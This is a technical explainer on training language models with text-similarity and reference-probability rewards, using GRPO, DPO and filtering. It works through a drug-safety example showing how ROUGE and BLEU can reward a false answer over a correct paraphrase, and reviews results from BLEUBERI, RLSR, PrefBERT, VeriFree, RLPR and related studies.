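Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses a group of candidates for the same prompt to set the baseline. Wang and colleagues, who train with it, explain that the older method PPO needs a separate model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces this estimate with the group's mean score, which saves memory and computation. The advantage of candidate i is

advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

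where rᵢ is its score. Candidates with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A further penalty usually discourages the policy from moving far from the model it started as.

Suppose the policy writes four answers about the drug: A and B from before, C ("The drug is safe for children"), and D ("It is safe"). Their ROUGE-1 scores have a mean of 0.572 and a standard deviation of 0.339, so A's advantage is (0.941 − 0.572)/0.339, or about 1.09. The table also gives the advantages under unsmoothed BLEU and under a strict checker that accepts only B. The checker rejects C and D because they omit the age limit, which makes their claims broader than the reference answer's.

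| Candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 | Advantage, ROUGE-1 | Advantage, BLEU | Advantage, strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The drug is not safe for children under five" | 0.941 | 1.09 | 0.81 | −0.58 |
| B: "Kids younger than five can take it safely" | 0.125 | −1.32 | −0.99 | 1.73 |
| C: "The drug is safe for children" | 0.857 | 0.84 | 1.17 | −0.58 |
| D: "It is safe" | 0.364 | −0.61 | −0.99 | −0.58 |

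With ROUGE-1, training reinforces the false answer (A) the most and suppresses the correct paraphrase (B) the most. BLEU ranks C above A because the "not" in A breaks up several word sequences that A would otherwise share with the reference answer. Training with BLEU still reinforces A and suppresses B.

In the usual form of GRPO, every token in a candidate gets the same advantage, so the "not" in A gets as much credit as "children". After "The drug is", training on A makes "not" more likely, while training on C makes "safe" more likely. The original version of GRPO also divides each candidate's effect by its length. Counting words as tokens, each word of A gets a weight of 1.09/9, or 0.12, and each word of C gets 0.84/6, or 0.14. This update could therefore still favour "safe" there, even though A has the larger advantage.

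An answer's advantage depends on how its score compares with the others in its group, so the same answer can be reinforced in one group and suppressed in another. If the policy had written only B, C and D, the advantage of C would rise from 0.84 to 1.34. If B had appeared with three answers that share no words with the reference answer, such as "Ask your doctor", its score of 0.125 would be the highest in the group and its advantage would be 1.73, the same as under the strict checker in the table. A correct paraphrase can therefore be reinforced early in training, when the alternatives are poor, and suppressed once the policy starts to produce near-copies of the reference.

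Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the advantages unchanged. Baseline rescaling, which spreads out BERTScore's crowded values for human readers, therefore has no effect on GRPO. For the same reason, four cosine similarities between 0.991 and 0.995 can produce advantages as large as four scores spread from 0 to 1. If a difference of a few thousandths reflects only a quirk of the encoder, GRPO still trains on it as strongly as it would on a large difference.

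When all the scores in a group are identical, none differs from the mean, so the advantages are all 0 and the scores don't change the policy. Exact match gives the four drug answers the same score because none is identical to the reference. It would also do so if all four were identical to it. Graded scores avoid this problem because they can distinguish between answers that all fall short, which is useful on hard prompts. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained with BLEU as the reward on the 5,000 prompts, out of 50,000, where the untrained model's BLEU was lowest. They found in preliminary tests that such prompts worked better than random ones.

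Wang and colleagues describe the rewards from checkers as sparse but precise. In the drug example, exact match gives no signal, while ROUGE-1 gives a strong signal that mostly favours the wrong answers. So a graded score is an advantage only when it ranks imperfect answers in roughly the right order.

### Training on pairs and on filtered answers

Developers can also turn the scores into preference pairs. They take a high-scoring and a low-scoring candidate for the same prompt and train the model to make the first more likely relative to the second. Direct preference optimization, a common method for this, minimises

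−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] ),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the other one, π₀ is the model before this training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds. The formula uses only the order of the two scores and ignores the size of the difference. If developers pair the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores in the drug example, A becomes the preferred answer and B the rejected one.

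Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined selection with generation in *BRIO*. They had BART write several summaries of each article and checked how often it gave a higher probability to the summary with the best ROUGE score than to the one with the worst. It did so only 54.8 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. They then trained BART with a ranking loss like the one in SimCLS, using the model's length-adjusted log-probability for each summary as the score. The figure rose to 79.6 per cent.

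A model trained on the ranking loss alone could choose between summaries but could no longer write them, so Liu and colleagues combined that loss with ordinary training on reference summaries. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 to 47.78 when the ranking loss had a weight of 100, but only to 46.83 with a weight of 1,000.

The higher ROUGE scores came with lower accuracy. *BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) used an automatic test that checks a summary against its article through questions about both. On the same news dataset, BART scored 80.6 on this test and BRIO 65.9. The reference summaries scored only 48.6, because they often included facts that the article didn't mention. The paper instead ranked each candidate by its average ROUGE score against the other candidates, on the theory that invented details would vary between candidates. This raised the score to 75.5, still below BART's.

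Ranking the candidates by agreement with each other, without using the reference answer, would still put the false answer (A) narrowly first and the correct paraphrase (B) last in the drug example. The average ROUGE-1 score against the other three candidates is 0.417 for A, 0.415 for C, 0.320 for D and 0.100 for B. The problem here is counting words, whatever text the candidate is compared with.

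The simplest way to train a generator on scores is to filter its outputs and fine-tune it on those that pass. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, does this for questions with short final answers, such as sums. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the developers keep the attempts whose answers match the reference. When the model gets a question wrong, they give it the right answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. If the new attempt reaches the right answer, they add its reasoning to the training data without the hint. They then train the original model on everything they kept and repeat the process with the improved model.

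Filtering is equivalent to giving a reward of 1 to each answer that passes and 0 to the rest, with no baseline. Rejected answers have no direct effect on the model, although they become less likely as the accepted ones gain probability. The filter checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning that reaches the right number by chance also goes into the training data. For free text such as the drug answers, requiring an exact match would reject every answer, so developers would have to set a threshold on a graded score instead. A ROUGE-1 threshold of 0.8 would keep A and C and reject B.

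## What happened when models were trained on text similarity

Much of the early experience with similarity rewards comes from machine translation, where reference translations were plentiful and BLEU was the usual test. Google used a reward that resembled BLEU to refine its 2016 neural translation system. BLEU scores rose, but human raters did not find the translations better. In 2020, Leshem Choshen and colleagues suspected that such gains might come from reinforcement learning making a model more confident in the outputs it already favours, rather than from the reward. In 2021, Samuel Kiegeland and Julia Kreutzer ran experiments in a wider range of settings and presented the results as evidence against this explanation.

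This history suggests two checks for any later success. People should prefer the new outputs, and a meaningless reward should not produce the same gain. Chang and colleagues list unstable training and degraded output among the problems of the earlier work. In 2025, they returned to BLEU with modern language models and ran a version of both checks.

### BLEU as a reward for assistants

Chang and colleagues trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All three were base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. The 5,000 training prompts were mostly writing tasks and came from a pool of 50,000 examples. People had written a little under half of the reference answers in that pool, and language models had written the rest. Llama handled chat prompts so poorly that it first needed supervised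 fine-tuning on the whole pool.

The team then trained each model with GRPO for one pass over the 5,000 prompts. The model wrote eight candidate answers per prompt, and each answer's reward was its BLEU score against the reference answer. For comparison, the team repeated the training with an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of BLEU and, for the Qwen models, with random numbers between 0 and 1. They also fine-tuned each model directly on the reference answers. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, judged the models' answers on four benchmarks of open-ended requests. The table gives the averages.

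| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, only the preliminary fine-tuning) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with a random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| The developers' own assistant version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

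The random reward tests Choshen's question. It raised the larger Qwen model's score by 1 point, compared with 10.3 for BLEU, and made the smaller model worse. So in this setting, the gains did depend on what the reward measured.

The comparison with SFT is less favourable to BLEU than it first looks. In one pass over the prompts, GRPO makes 1,250 updates, because each batch of 32 holds eight candidates for only four prompts, while SFT makes about 156. When Chang and colleagues ran SFT for 1,250 updates as well, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models. On Llama, BLEU finished 0.1 points ahead of the longer SFT run but a point behind the shorter one. They point out that no comparison between two such different methods is strictly fair. Even so, the results are good evidence that BLEU can work as a reward, but little evidence that it teaches a model more than SFT on the same reference answers.

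BLEU came close to the reward model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gap in the averages comes almost entirely from MT-Bench, the smallest benchmark, with 80 questions. The model trained with BLEU scored 70.8 there, and the one trained with the reward model scored 76.8. On the other three benchmarks, which have 500 to 1,024 prompts each, the two models were within 0.6 points of each other. BLEU is also much faster to compute. A fast implementation scored an answer in 0.0008 seconds, while the reward model took 0.0393 seconds.

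On the creative tasks in one benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored almost as high after training with BLEU (66.7) as with the reward model (67.2), even though a good creative answer can look nothing like the reference answer. It scored 60.4 after one pass of SFT.

The choice of training prompts mattered a great deal. In runs with only 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 when trained on the prompts where its BLEU had been lowest and 40.7 when trained on random prompts. When trained on the prompts where its BLEU had been highest, it averaged 33.4, which is below the untrained model's 34.3.

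An example in the paper suggests why. When asked for headlines about a discovery in renewable energy, the untrained model produced a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, partly in Korean. BLEU easily separates an attempt at the task from unrelated text, even though it may score the false drug answer above the correct paraphrase. The low-scoring prompts probably included many such failures. If so, much of the gain came from learning to respond to the request at all, which would also explain why 1,000 prompts were enough.

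### Facts and human preferences

The paper's most surprising claim is that training with BLEU made answers more factual. Chang and colleagues measured this with VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate claims and searches the web for evidence on each. The score depends on the share of claims the evidence supports and on whether the answer contains enough supported claims. Contradicted claims and claims the search can't settle both count as unsupported.

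On two sets of 100 questions that call for long answers, the BLEU-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B did better than the versions trained by SFT or with the reward model. On 200 shorter questions, many of which depend on recent events, it did about as well as the version trained with the reward model.

This finding is compatible with BLEU's insensitivity to a single "not", though the two seem to conflict. A reference answer to a factual question contains names, dates and figures that have few alternative wordings, so an answer with the right figure matches more word sequences than an answer with the wrong one. Negations and loosened conditions provide much less text to match. The paper also acknowledges that VeriScore checks the claims in a response, but not necessarily whether they answer the question.

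Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 per cent of pairs, the other in 52.5 per cent. The paper concludes from this that people find the two models' answers equally good.

That conclusion favours the BLEU-trained answers a little because "at least as good" includes ties. The second annotator must have preferred the reward model's answer in 47.5 per cent of pairs, so if that annotator called more than 5 per cent of the pairs ties, the BLEU-trained answers lost more often than they won. Ties seem to have been common, since both annotators expressed a clear preference in only 63 of the 120 pairs. In those 63, their agreement had a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is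 perfect agreement. Both annotators co-wrote the paper, although they had not helped to set up the comparison.

The study therefore only partly passes the human check. It suggests that people see no large difference between the results of training with BLEU and training with a reward model. But the annotators didn't compare BLEU with SFT, which would show whether reinforcement learning improved the model enough to justify the extra training.

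### Embedding similarity as a reward

Wang and colleagues used embeddings to give credit to answers that express the reference answer's meaning in different words. They modelled their method, RLSR, on the fine-tuning service that OpenAI is now withdrawing. They list semantic similarity among that service's graders, but OpenAI's documentation offers the measure only for testing.

Wang and colleagues ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, using 100,000 examples from each of two collections of instructions and answers, Tulu and Infinity. They tried a small encoder with 33 million parameters and a large one with 8 billion. The small encoder reads only the first 512 tokens of an answer, so later tokens could not affect the reward. The figures below are for the small encoder unless stated otherwise.

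The main result comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the Infinity data, its win rate was 21.01 per cent after SFT, 26.34 per cent after RLSR and 30.73 per cent after SFT followed by RLSR.

These are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers. Without the correction, the three figures are 19.56, 22.57 and 22.64 per cent, so adding SFT before RLSR made almost no difference. With the Tulu data, the untrained model had an uncorrected win rate of 9.70 per cent, higher than that of every trained version. Its answers were more than seven times as long as those of the version trained with RLSR. Correcting for length is reasonable, but with the Tulu data, whether training appears to have helped depends on the correction.

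RLSR didn't always beat SFT on the corrected figures either. With Infinity, Llama reached 14.92 per cent after SFT and 11.17 after RLSR. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 37.10 after SFT and 35.94 after RLSR, although RLSR reached 42.21 with the large encoder. The paper's most consistent result is that SFT followed by RLSR beat SFT alone in all six combinations of model and data.

Results on the IFEval benchmark help explain why combining SFT with RLSR works. IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. With the Tulu data, Llama scored 17.99 before training, 58.39 after SFT and 20.62 after RLSR. SFT also beat RLSR on both Qwen models. But SFT followed by RLSR scored highest on all three models, with 62.71 for Llama.

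A single vector for a whole answer probably contains little information about whether the answer has 90 words or 110, so the reward can't do much to teach a word limit. A model can learn such limits by copying reference answers that respect them. The paper's title says that RLSR outperforms SFT in instruction following, but RLSR alone does not do so on this instruction-following test with these data.

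The mathematics scores are mixed. The table shows them for the Tulu data on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school-level word problems).

| Benchmark and model | Untrained | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.00 | 10.12 | 13.82 | 10.84 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.00 | 20.00 | 24.30 | 17.36 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-32B | 35.78 | 33.24 | 33.02 | 30.68 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 49.81 | 58.61 | 59.67 | 68.16 |
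| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.50 | 73.46 | 83.17 | 76.27 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B | 84.61 | 87.95 | 91.66 | 90.52 |

Every kind of training lowered the MATH score, and the combination that did best on AlpacaEval lowered it most for the two Qwen models. On GSM8K, RLSR alone helped all three models. On another set of hard problems, SFT followed by RLSR raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 22.81 to 27.19, although the same training lowered its MATH score by more than 7 points. When scores on mathematics benchmarks move in opposite directions like this, part of the change may come from how the model formats its answers and how each benchmark's scoring parses them.

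### Does a similarity reward preserve older skills?

RLSR often beat SFT because SFT had made the model worse. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Llama scored 32.95 before training on Tulu, 23.11 after SFT and 32.72 after RLSR. RLSR roughly preserved the model's original performance on this test but didn't improve it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this preservation the main argument of *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. The "alignment tax" of the title is the general ability that a model loses when it learns something narrow, in this case Tibetan. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines.

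The model needed a short round of SFT on 5,000 examples before it could write usable Tibetan. GRPO then rewarded it for similarity to the reference text, measured by an encoder the team had trained on matching Tibetan and Chinese sentences. Similarity below a minimum level earned no reward. A separate reward for staying in one language was necessary because a multilingual encoder could give high scores to text that mixed Tibetan and Chinese.

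Zhang and colleagues report that, after the translation training, the model scored 5.15 points higher than the SFT version on a Chinese reading test. LLM judges also preferred the model's headlines to the SFT version's, with a win rate 16.1 per cent higher, even though its headlines shared fewer word sequences with the references. An embedding reward can therefore lead to outputs that a judge prefers but that are worded less like the reference. A reward based on BLEU or ROUGE would discourage such outputs.

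It is less clear whether the reward itself preserved older skills. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, of 0.00002 for SFT and 0.0000005 for GRPO, a 40-fold difference. SFT also went through its data three times and GRPO only once. In the RLSR experiments, the SFT rate was 30 times the reinforcement learning rate for Llama and 10 times for the Qwen models. Different methods need different rates, but a model whose weights change less usually forgets less, whatever it is learning. Neither comparison separates the effect of the reward from that of smaller updates.

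### When ROUGE and BERTScore made models worse

Li and colleagues, who developed PrefBERT, got much less encouraging results with standard similarity measures. They used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had already instruction-tuned to act as assistants, on about 29,500 prompts that call for long answers. The reward came from ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT or a conventional reward model.

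GPT-4 rated the answers to about 3,300 test prompts from 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors also rated answers to 150 of the prompts without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the results for the model with 3 billion parameters.

| Training | GPT-4's rating | Authors' rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
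| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| SFT | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the models lower after training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore than before. The rating fell more for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore. Training on PrefBERT instead raised that model's rating to 3.74.

Training did raise the reward. The larger model's BERTScore rose by about 0.25, while GPT-4's ratings of its answers fell. The authors rated both models slightly above the starting point, but the differences of 0.10 and 0.02 are too small to mean much in a sample of 150 prompts. The paper describes the answers as generic and sometimes repetitive. For example, when a prompt asked for a list of AI technologies to be sorted into categories, these models tended to define each technology instead.

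Li and colleagues suspect that ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave too weak a signal, because the rewards changed so little. That can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO turns even small differences into full-sized updates. More likely, the small differences had little to do with quality.

PrefBERT clearly did better with GPT-4 as the judge. Its human results are harder to interpret because the published figures are inconsistent. The overall rating is 3.36, but the ratings on the three datasets range from 3.5 to 3.6, and an average can't be lower than all the values it averages. If the dataset ratings are right, the table understates PrefBERT's advantage.

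PrefBERT is also only loosely a similarity measure. It was trained on human ratings, so it can reward clear structure or good prose that the reference answer lacks. After training with PrefBERT, the model used headings, lists and similar formatting in 81 per cent of its answers, up from 29 per cent. Training with ROUGE-L instead lowered the figure to 22 per cent.

The reward model's row gives a reason to be cautious about LLM judges. GPT-4 rated the answers from the model trained with it highest of all, but the human raters put them below everything except SFT and complained that they were far too long. In the BLEU experiments, training with the reward model led to shorter answers than training with BLEU on the two Qwen models and longer ones on Llama, so a preference for long answers in judging can't explain the reward model's higher averages on Qwen. But the benchmark averages in those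 experiments also depend on LLM judges.

### Matching names, numbers and code

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower form of overlap. It trains a model to reconstruct a short text from activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes that text. The original text is the reference answer. The model writes eight reconstructions for each set of activations and is then trained on pairs of better and worse ones, using direct preference optimization.

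One reward was the F1 between the names and numbers in the reconstruction and those in the original. Another was whether a second model, given only the reconstruction, could answer a question about the original's main point. Zhao and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 how well each reward preserved the main point and a specific detail.

| Reward | Main point | Detail | F1 for names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
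| None | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| Names and numbers | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| Main point | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |

Rewarding matched names and numbers produced slightly more matches but no other improvement. Rewarding the main point improved both the main point and the detail, even though it lowered the overlap in names and numbers. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the reward and graded the test. This problem doesn't affect the small gain from the overlap reward, because the model never trained on the judge's scores in that run.

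Zhao and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on only the better reconstruction in each pair, much like STaR's filtering. With pairs chosen by a mixture of the rewards, this raised the main-point score only to 0.257, while training on the contrast between the better and worse reconstructions raised it to 0.334. Similarity scores may therefore be more useful for teaching a model what to avoid than for collecting good examples to copy.

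SWE-RL, which Meta published in 2025, applies a similarity reward to programming by rewarding a model for writing a code change that resembles the one a software project accepted. Two quite different changes can fix the same bug, so this reward, like other similarity rewards, can give a correct answer a low score. In programming, though, one can check the answer independently by running the code.

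SWE-RL was tested on SWE-bench Verified, which has turned out to be a poor benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Scores on it are now weak evidence that any training method works, including SWE-RL.

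### Why the recent results look better

Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger base models, better reference answers and better training algorithms. Of the three, the algorithm has the least support in their results, because plain SFT did about as well with the same number of updates.

The starting model seems to matter more. Reinforcement learning changes how often a model gives responses it can already produce. A modern base model can already produce good answers to most everyday requests, even if it often doesn't, so the reward only has to make those answers more frequent. A side effect in the BLEU experiments fits this account. After training, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6 per cent of its responses with "Certainly!", a phrase that appears in under 1 per cent of the reference answers. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency from the model's original training.

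The quality of the reference answers matters too. Two studies that used BERTScore as the reward got opposite results under different conditions. Chang and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 1,000 difficult prompts with five reference answers each, and its benchmark average rose from 34.3 to 44.2. When Li and colleagues trained models that could already answer requests, GPT-4's ratings of the models' answers fell. Their reference answers came from an internet forum, an older OpenAI model and ordinary web documents.

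SFT trains a model to write like the reference answers, so its results roughly indicate how good those answers were in each study. In the BLEU experiments, one pass of SFT raised all three models' benchmark averages by 2.1 to 5.7 points. In Li and colleagues' study, SFT lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's rating by one point.

A reward for similarity pulls a model towards the reference answers, so it should help when they are better than what the model already writes and hurt when they are worse. Both studies fit that pattern but don't prove it, because they also differ in their starting models, prompts and tests. Using BLEU to train an instruction-tuned model on excellent reference answers would help separate these explanations.

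The tests have become easier in one respect. Google's raters compared translations from a system that already translated well, so the differences were small. In the recent benchmarks, training starts from base models that may ignore the request or never stop writing, and almost any training that fixes this produces a large gain. These benchmarks also rely mostly on LLM judges, whose ratings can differ sharply from people's, as the 710-word answers showed. Chang and colleagues and Li and colleagues did use human raters, but chose them from the papers' own authors, and Wang and colleagues used only automatic benchmarks.

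## Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

BLEU, BERTScore and embedding similarity all compare two finished texts. In 2025, several research groups instead used the probability that the policy itself assigns to the reference answer as the reward. This suits questions where the policy writes out its reasoning before its final answer, because sound reasoning should make the reference answer a likely continuation.

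Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The model reads a question and writes its reasoning. If it has also written a final answer, a program removes that answer and puts the reference answer in its place. The model then reads the combined text and gives a probability to each token of the reference answer, based on everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the reward,

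R = π(a* | x, z),

where x is the question, z is the reasoning and a* is the reference answer. The extra step costs little, because a model can read a given text much faster than it can write one token by token.

The reasoning and the reference answer need to be joined carefully, because models split text into tokens differently depending on the neighbouring characters. A careless cut can give the model a sequence of tokens that it would never have produced. When Zhou and colleagues cut the text at the visible end of the marker that introduces the answer, training became unstable. Cutting one character earlier, where the tokens always divide the same way, solved the problem.

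### The link with exact match

Suppose that, after some reasoning, the model has a 30 per cent chance of writing exactly the reference answer. An exact-match reward is then 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.3. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. If only one string counts as correct, the two rewards push the model in the same direction on average, but VeriFree removes the randomness of sampling the final answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that its updates are never noisier than those of exact match.

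Each attempt i changes the model's settings in the direction

(Rᵢ − bᵢ) ∇ log π(zᵢ | x) + Rᵢ ∇ log π(a* | x, zᵢ),

where the baseline bᵢ is the average reward of the other attempts at the same question. The first part is the REINFORCE update, applied to the reasoning. The second part trains the model to write the reference answer after that reasoning, as supervised fine-tuning would, but in proportion to how probable the answer already was.

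Like exact match, VeriFree can undervalue a correct answer in another form. The probability of the reference answer "8/5" may be low if sound reasoning leads the model to write "1.6". To see how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues collected equivalent correct answers for a set of mathematics problems and trained a small model with and without them. The extra answers improved the results only slightly. But mathematical answers have relatively few common forms, so the problem could be much worse for answers in ordinary prose.

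The main experiments used about 61,000 questions, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2 after training with VeriFree and 65.9 after training with a separate verifier model. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9 and 47.0, respectively. These are good results for a method that needs no verifier, but MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, so they are weak evidence of how well the method works on questions with many acceptable wordings.

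### Averaging over tokens

Multiplying token probabilities works poorly for longer answers, because one unlikely token can sharply lower the score. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *RLPR* with a three-token answer. The reasoning in one attempt gives the tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and the reasoning in another gives them 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, so the second reward is five times the first because of a difference of 0.04 on a single token, which might mean only that the model would have preferred a synonym. The means are much closer, at 0.537 and 0.55.

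RLPR therefore uses the mean. It also subtracts a baseline r₀, the mean probability of the same tokens when the reference answer follows the question directly, with no reasoning in between:

R = (1/n) Σ pₜ − r₀, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Here pₜ is the probability of token t and n is the number of tokens in the reference answer. Some answers are easy to guess from the question alone, so the subtraction is meant to leave only the credit due to the reasoning. GRPO cancels out a constant subtracted from every attempt's reward, so there the subtraction could matter only through the limits on the reward, which give 0 to every attempt whose reasoning made the reference answer less likely. Without the subtraction, the trained model scored 2.7 points lower on one benchmark and 2.4 lower on another.

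Taking the mean reduces the penalty for unusual wording, but also the penalty for errors. In the earlier example, the reference answer is "The drug is safe for children under five", and here each word counts as a token. One attempt wrongly concludes that the drug is dangerous. The model then gives "safe" a probability of 0.01 but gives the other seven words 0.9 each, because they fit either conclusion. A second attempt reasons correctly but leads towards a sentence that starts with "Kids", so "The" gets 0.3, "drug" gets 0.4 and the other six words get 0.9 each.

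The mean ranks the wrong reasoning higher, at 0.79 against 0.76 for the correct reasoning. The product ranks them correctly, at 0.005 and 0.064. With other numbers, the mean could easily do better, so neither formula is safe for every answer. One possible remedy is to find the tokens that depend on the reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Direct Reasoning Optimization, which gives more weight to reference tokens whose probability varies most between attempts. In the drug example, that would probably increase the weight of "safe".

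Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions and tested it on four general benchmarks and three mathematical ones. The table compares RLPR with a rule-based checker, General Reasoner (a model trained using a separate verifier) and their own reproduction of VeriFree.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Rule-based checker | General Reasoner | VeriFree | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
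| MMLU-Pro | 45.3 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.2 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 37.6 |
| TheoremQA | 41.4 | 52.2 | 52.1 | 47.6 | 55.4 |
| WebInstruct | 60.4 | 75.3 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 78.0 |
| Minerva | 37.6 | 54.9 | 51.7 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| AIME 24 | 6.5 | 17.7 | 16.0 | 12.5 | 16.3 |
| Average | 40.9 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 49.4 | 53.6 |

RLPR has the highest average, but its improvement of 12.7 points is close to the rule-based checker's 11.7. The gap was larger on Llama-3.1-8B, where RLPR averaged 42.3 and the checker 38.5. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean in RLPR with the product, the TheoremQA score fell from 55.4 to 33.5, which is below the untrained model's score. Their questions included some with the longer answers that VeriFree leaves out.

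The researchers also tested the reward against human judgement. People marked eight responses to each question as right or wrong, and the researchers kept 50 questions from each of two datasets. They measured how often a correct response received a higher reward than an incorrect one; guessing would give 0.5. On general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a trained verifier 0.69, and the probability reward beat the verifier by at least 20 per cent. Even a model with half a billion parameters gave better rewards than the verifier. The exact margin is uncertain with only 50 questions per dataset, but this is fairly strong evidence that the probability of a reference answer is related to correctness.

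### Using the logarithm

Another option is to keep the product but take its logarithm,

R = log π(a* | x, z) = Σ log pₜ.

The log-probability reward is the supervised fine-tuning loss with its sign reversed, except that the model's own reasoning comes before the answer. The logarithm preserves differences between very small probabilities. For example, 0.001 and 0.0001 differ by only 0.0009, but their natural logarithms differ by 2.3, as do those of 0.9 and 0.09.

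Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, proposed a variant called JEPO, for Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization. They want to increase the overall chance of the reference answer, averaged over all the reasoning that the model might write. The average of the logarithms underestimates the logarithm of that average, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. JEPO reduces the error by scoring G attempts together:

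R = log [ (1/G) Σ π(a* | x, zᵢ) ].

JEPO computes the baseline for each attempt by applying the same formula to the other attempts. Suppose two attempts give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. Under the plain log-probability reward, with each attempt's reward as the baseline for the other, the good attempt gets +6.8 and the poor one gets −6.8. Under JEPO, they get +6.1 and −0.7. JEPO penalizes the poor attempt much less because one good attempt is enough to give the group a high score.

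Zhou and colleagues object to the plain log-probability reward because it trains the model on the reference answer at full weight after every attempt, however bad the reasoning was. In their example, the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the correct answer is 6. Training still pushes the model to write "6" next, so it may learn to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree reduces this effect by weighting that training by the probability of the reference answer. JEPO also reduces it when there are several attempts, because it weights each attempt by its share of the group's total probability.

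### Short answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards under the same conditions. The team, mostly from Meta, trained two 3-billion-parameter assistant models, one Llama and one Qwen. The table shows Qwen's results on the MATH benchmark. The first two columns give the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, when the model always takes the most probable next token and when it samples at random. Lower perplexity means the model assigns the reference answers a higher probability.

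| Reward | Most probable token | Random sampling | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.92 |
| Exact match | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.25 |
| Probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.85 |
| Mean token probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.55 |

All four rewards work about equally well when the model always picks the most probable token. With random sampling, the model trained on log-probability does much worse than the one trained on exact match, although the log-probability model has by far the best perplexity. Both results come from the logarithm, which heavily penalises a model for giving the reference answer almost no probability. The model therefore learns to spread some probability over every plausible answer. This improves perplexity because the model is confidently wrong less often, but it also makes a random sample more likely to be wrong.

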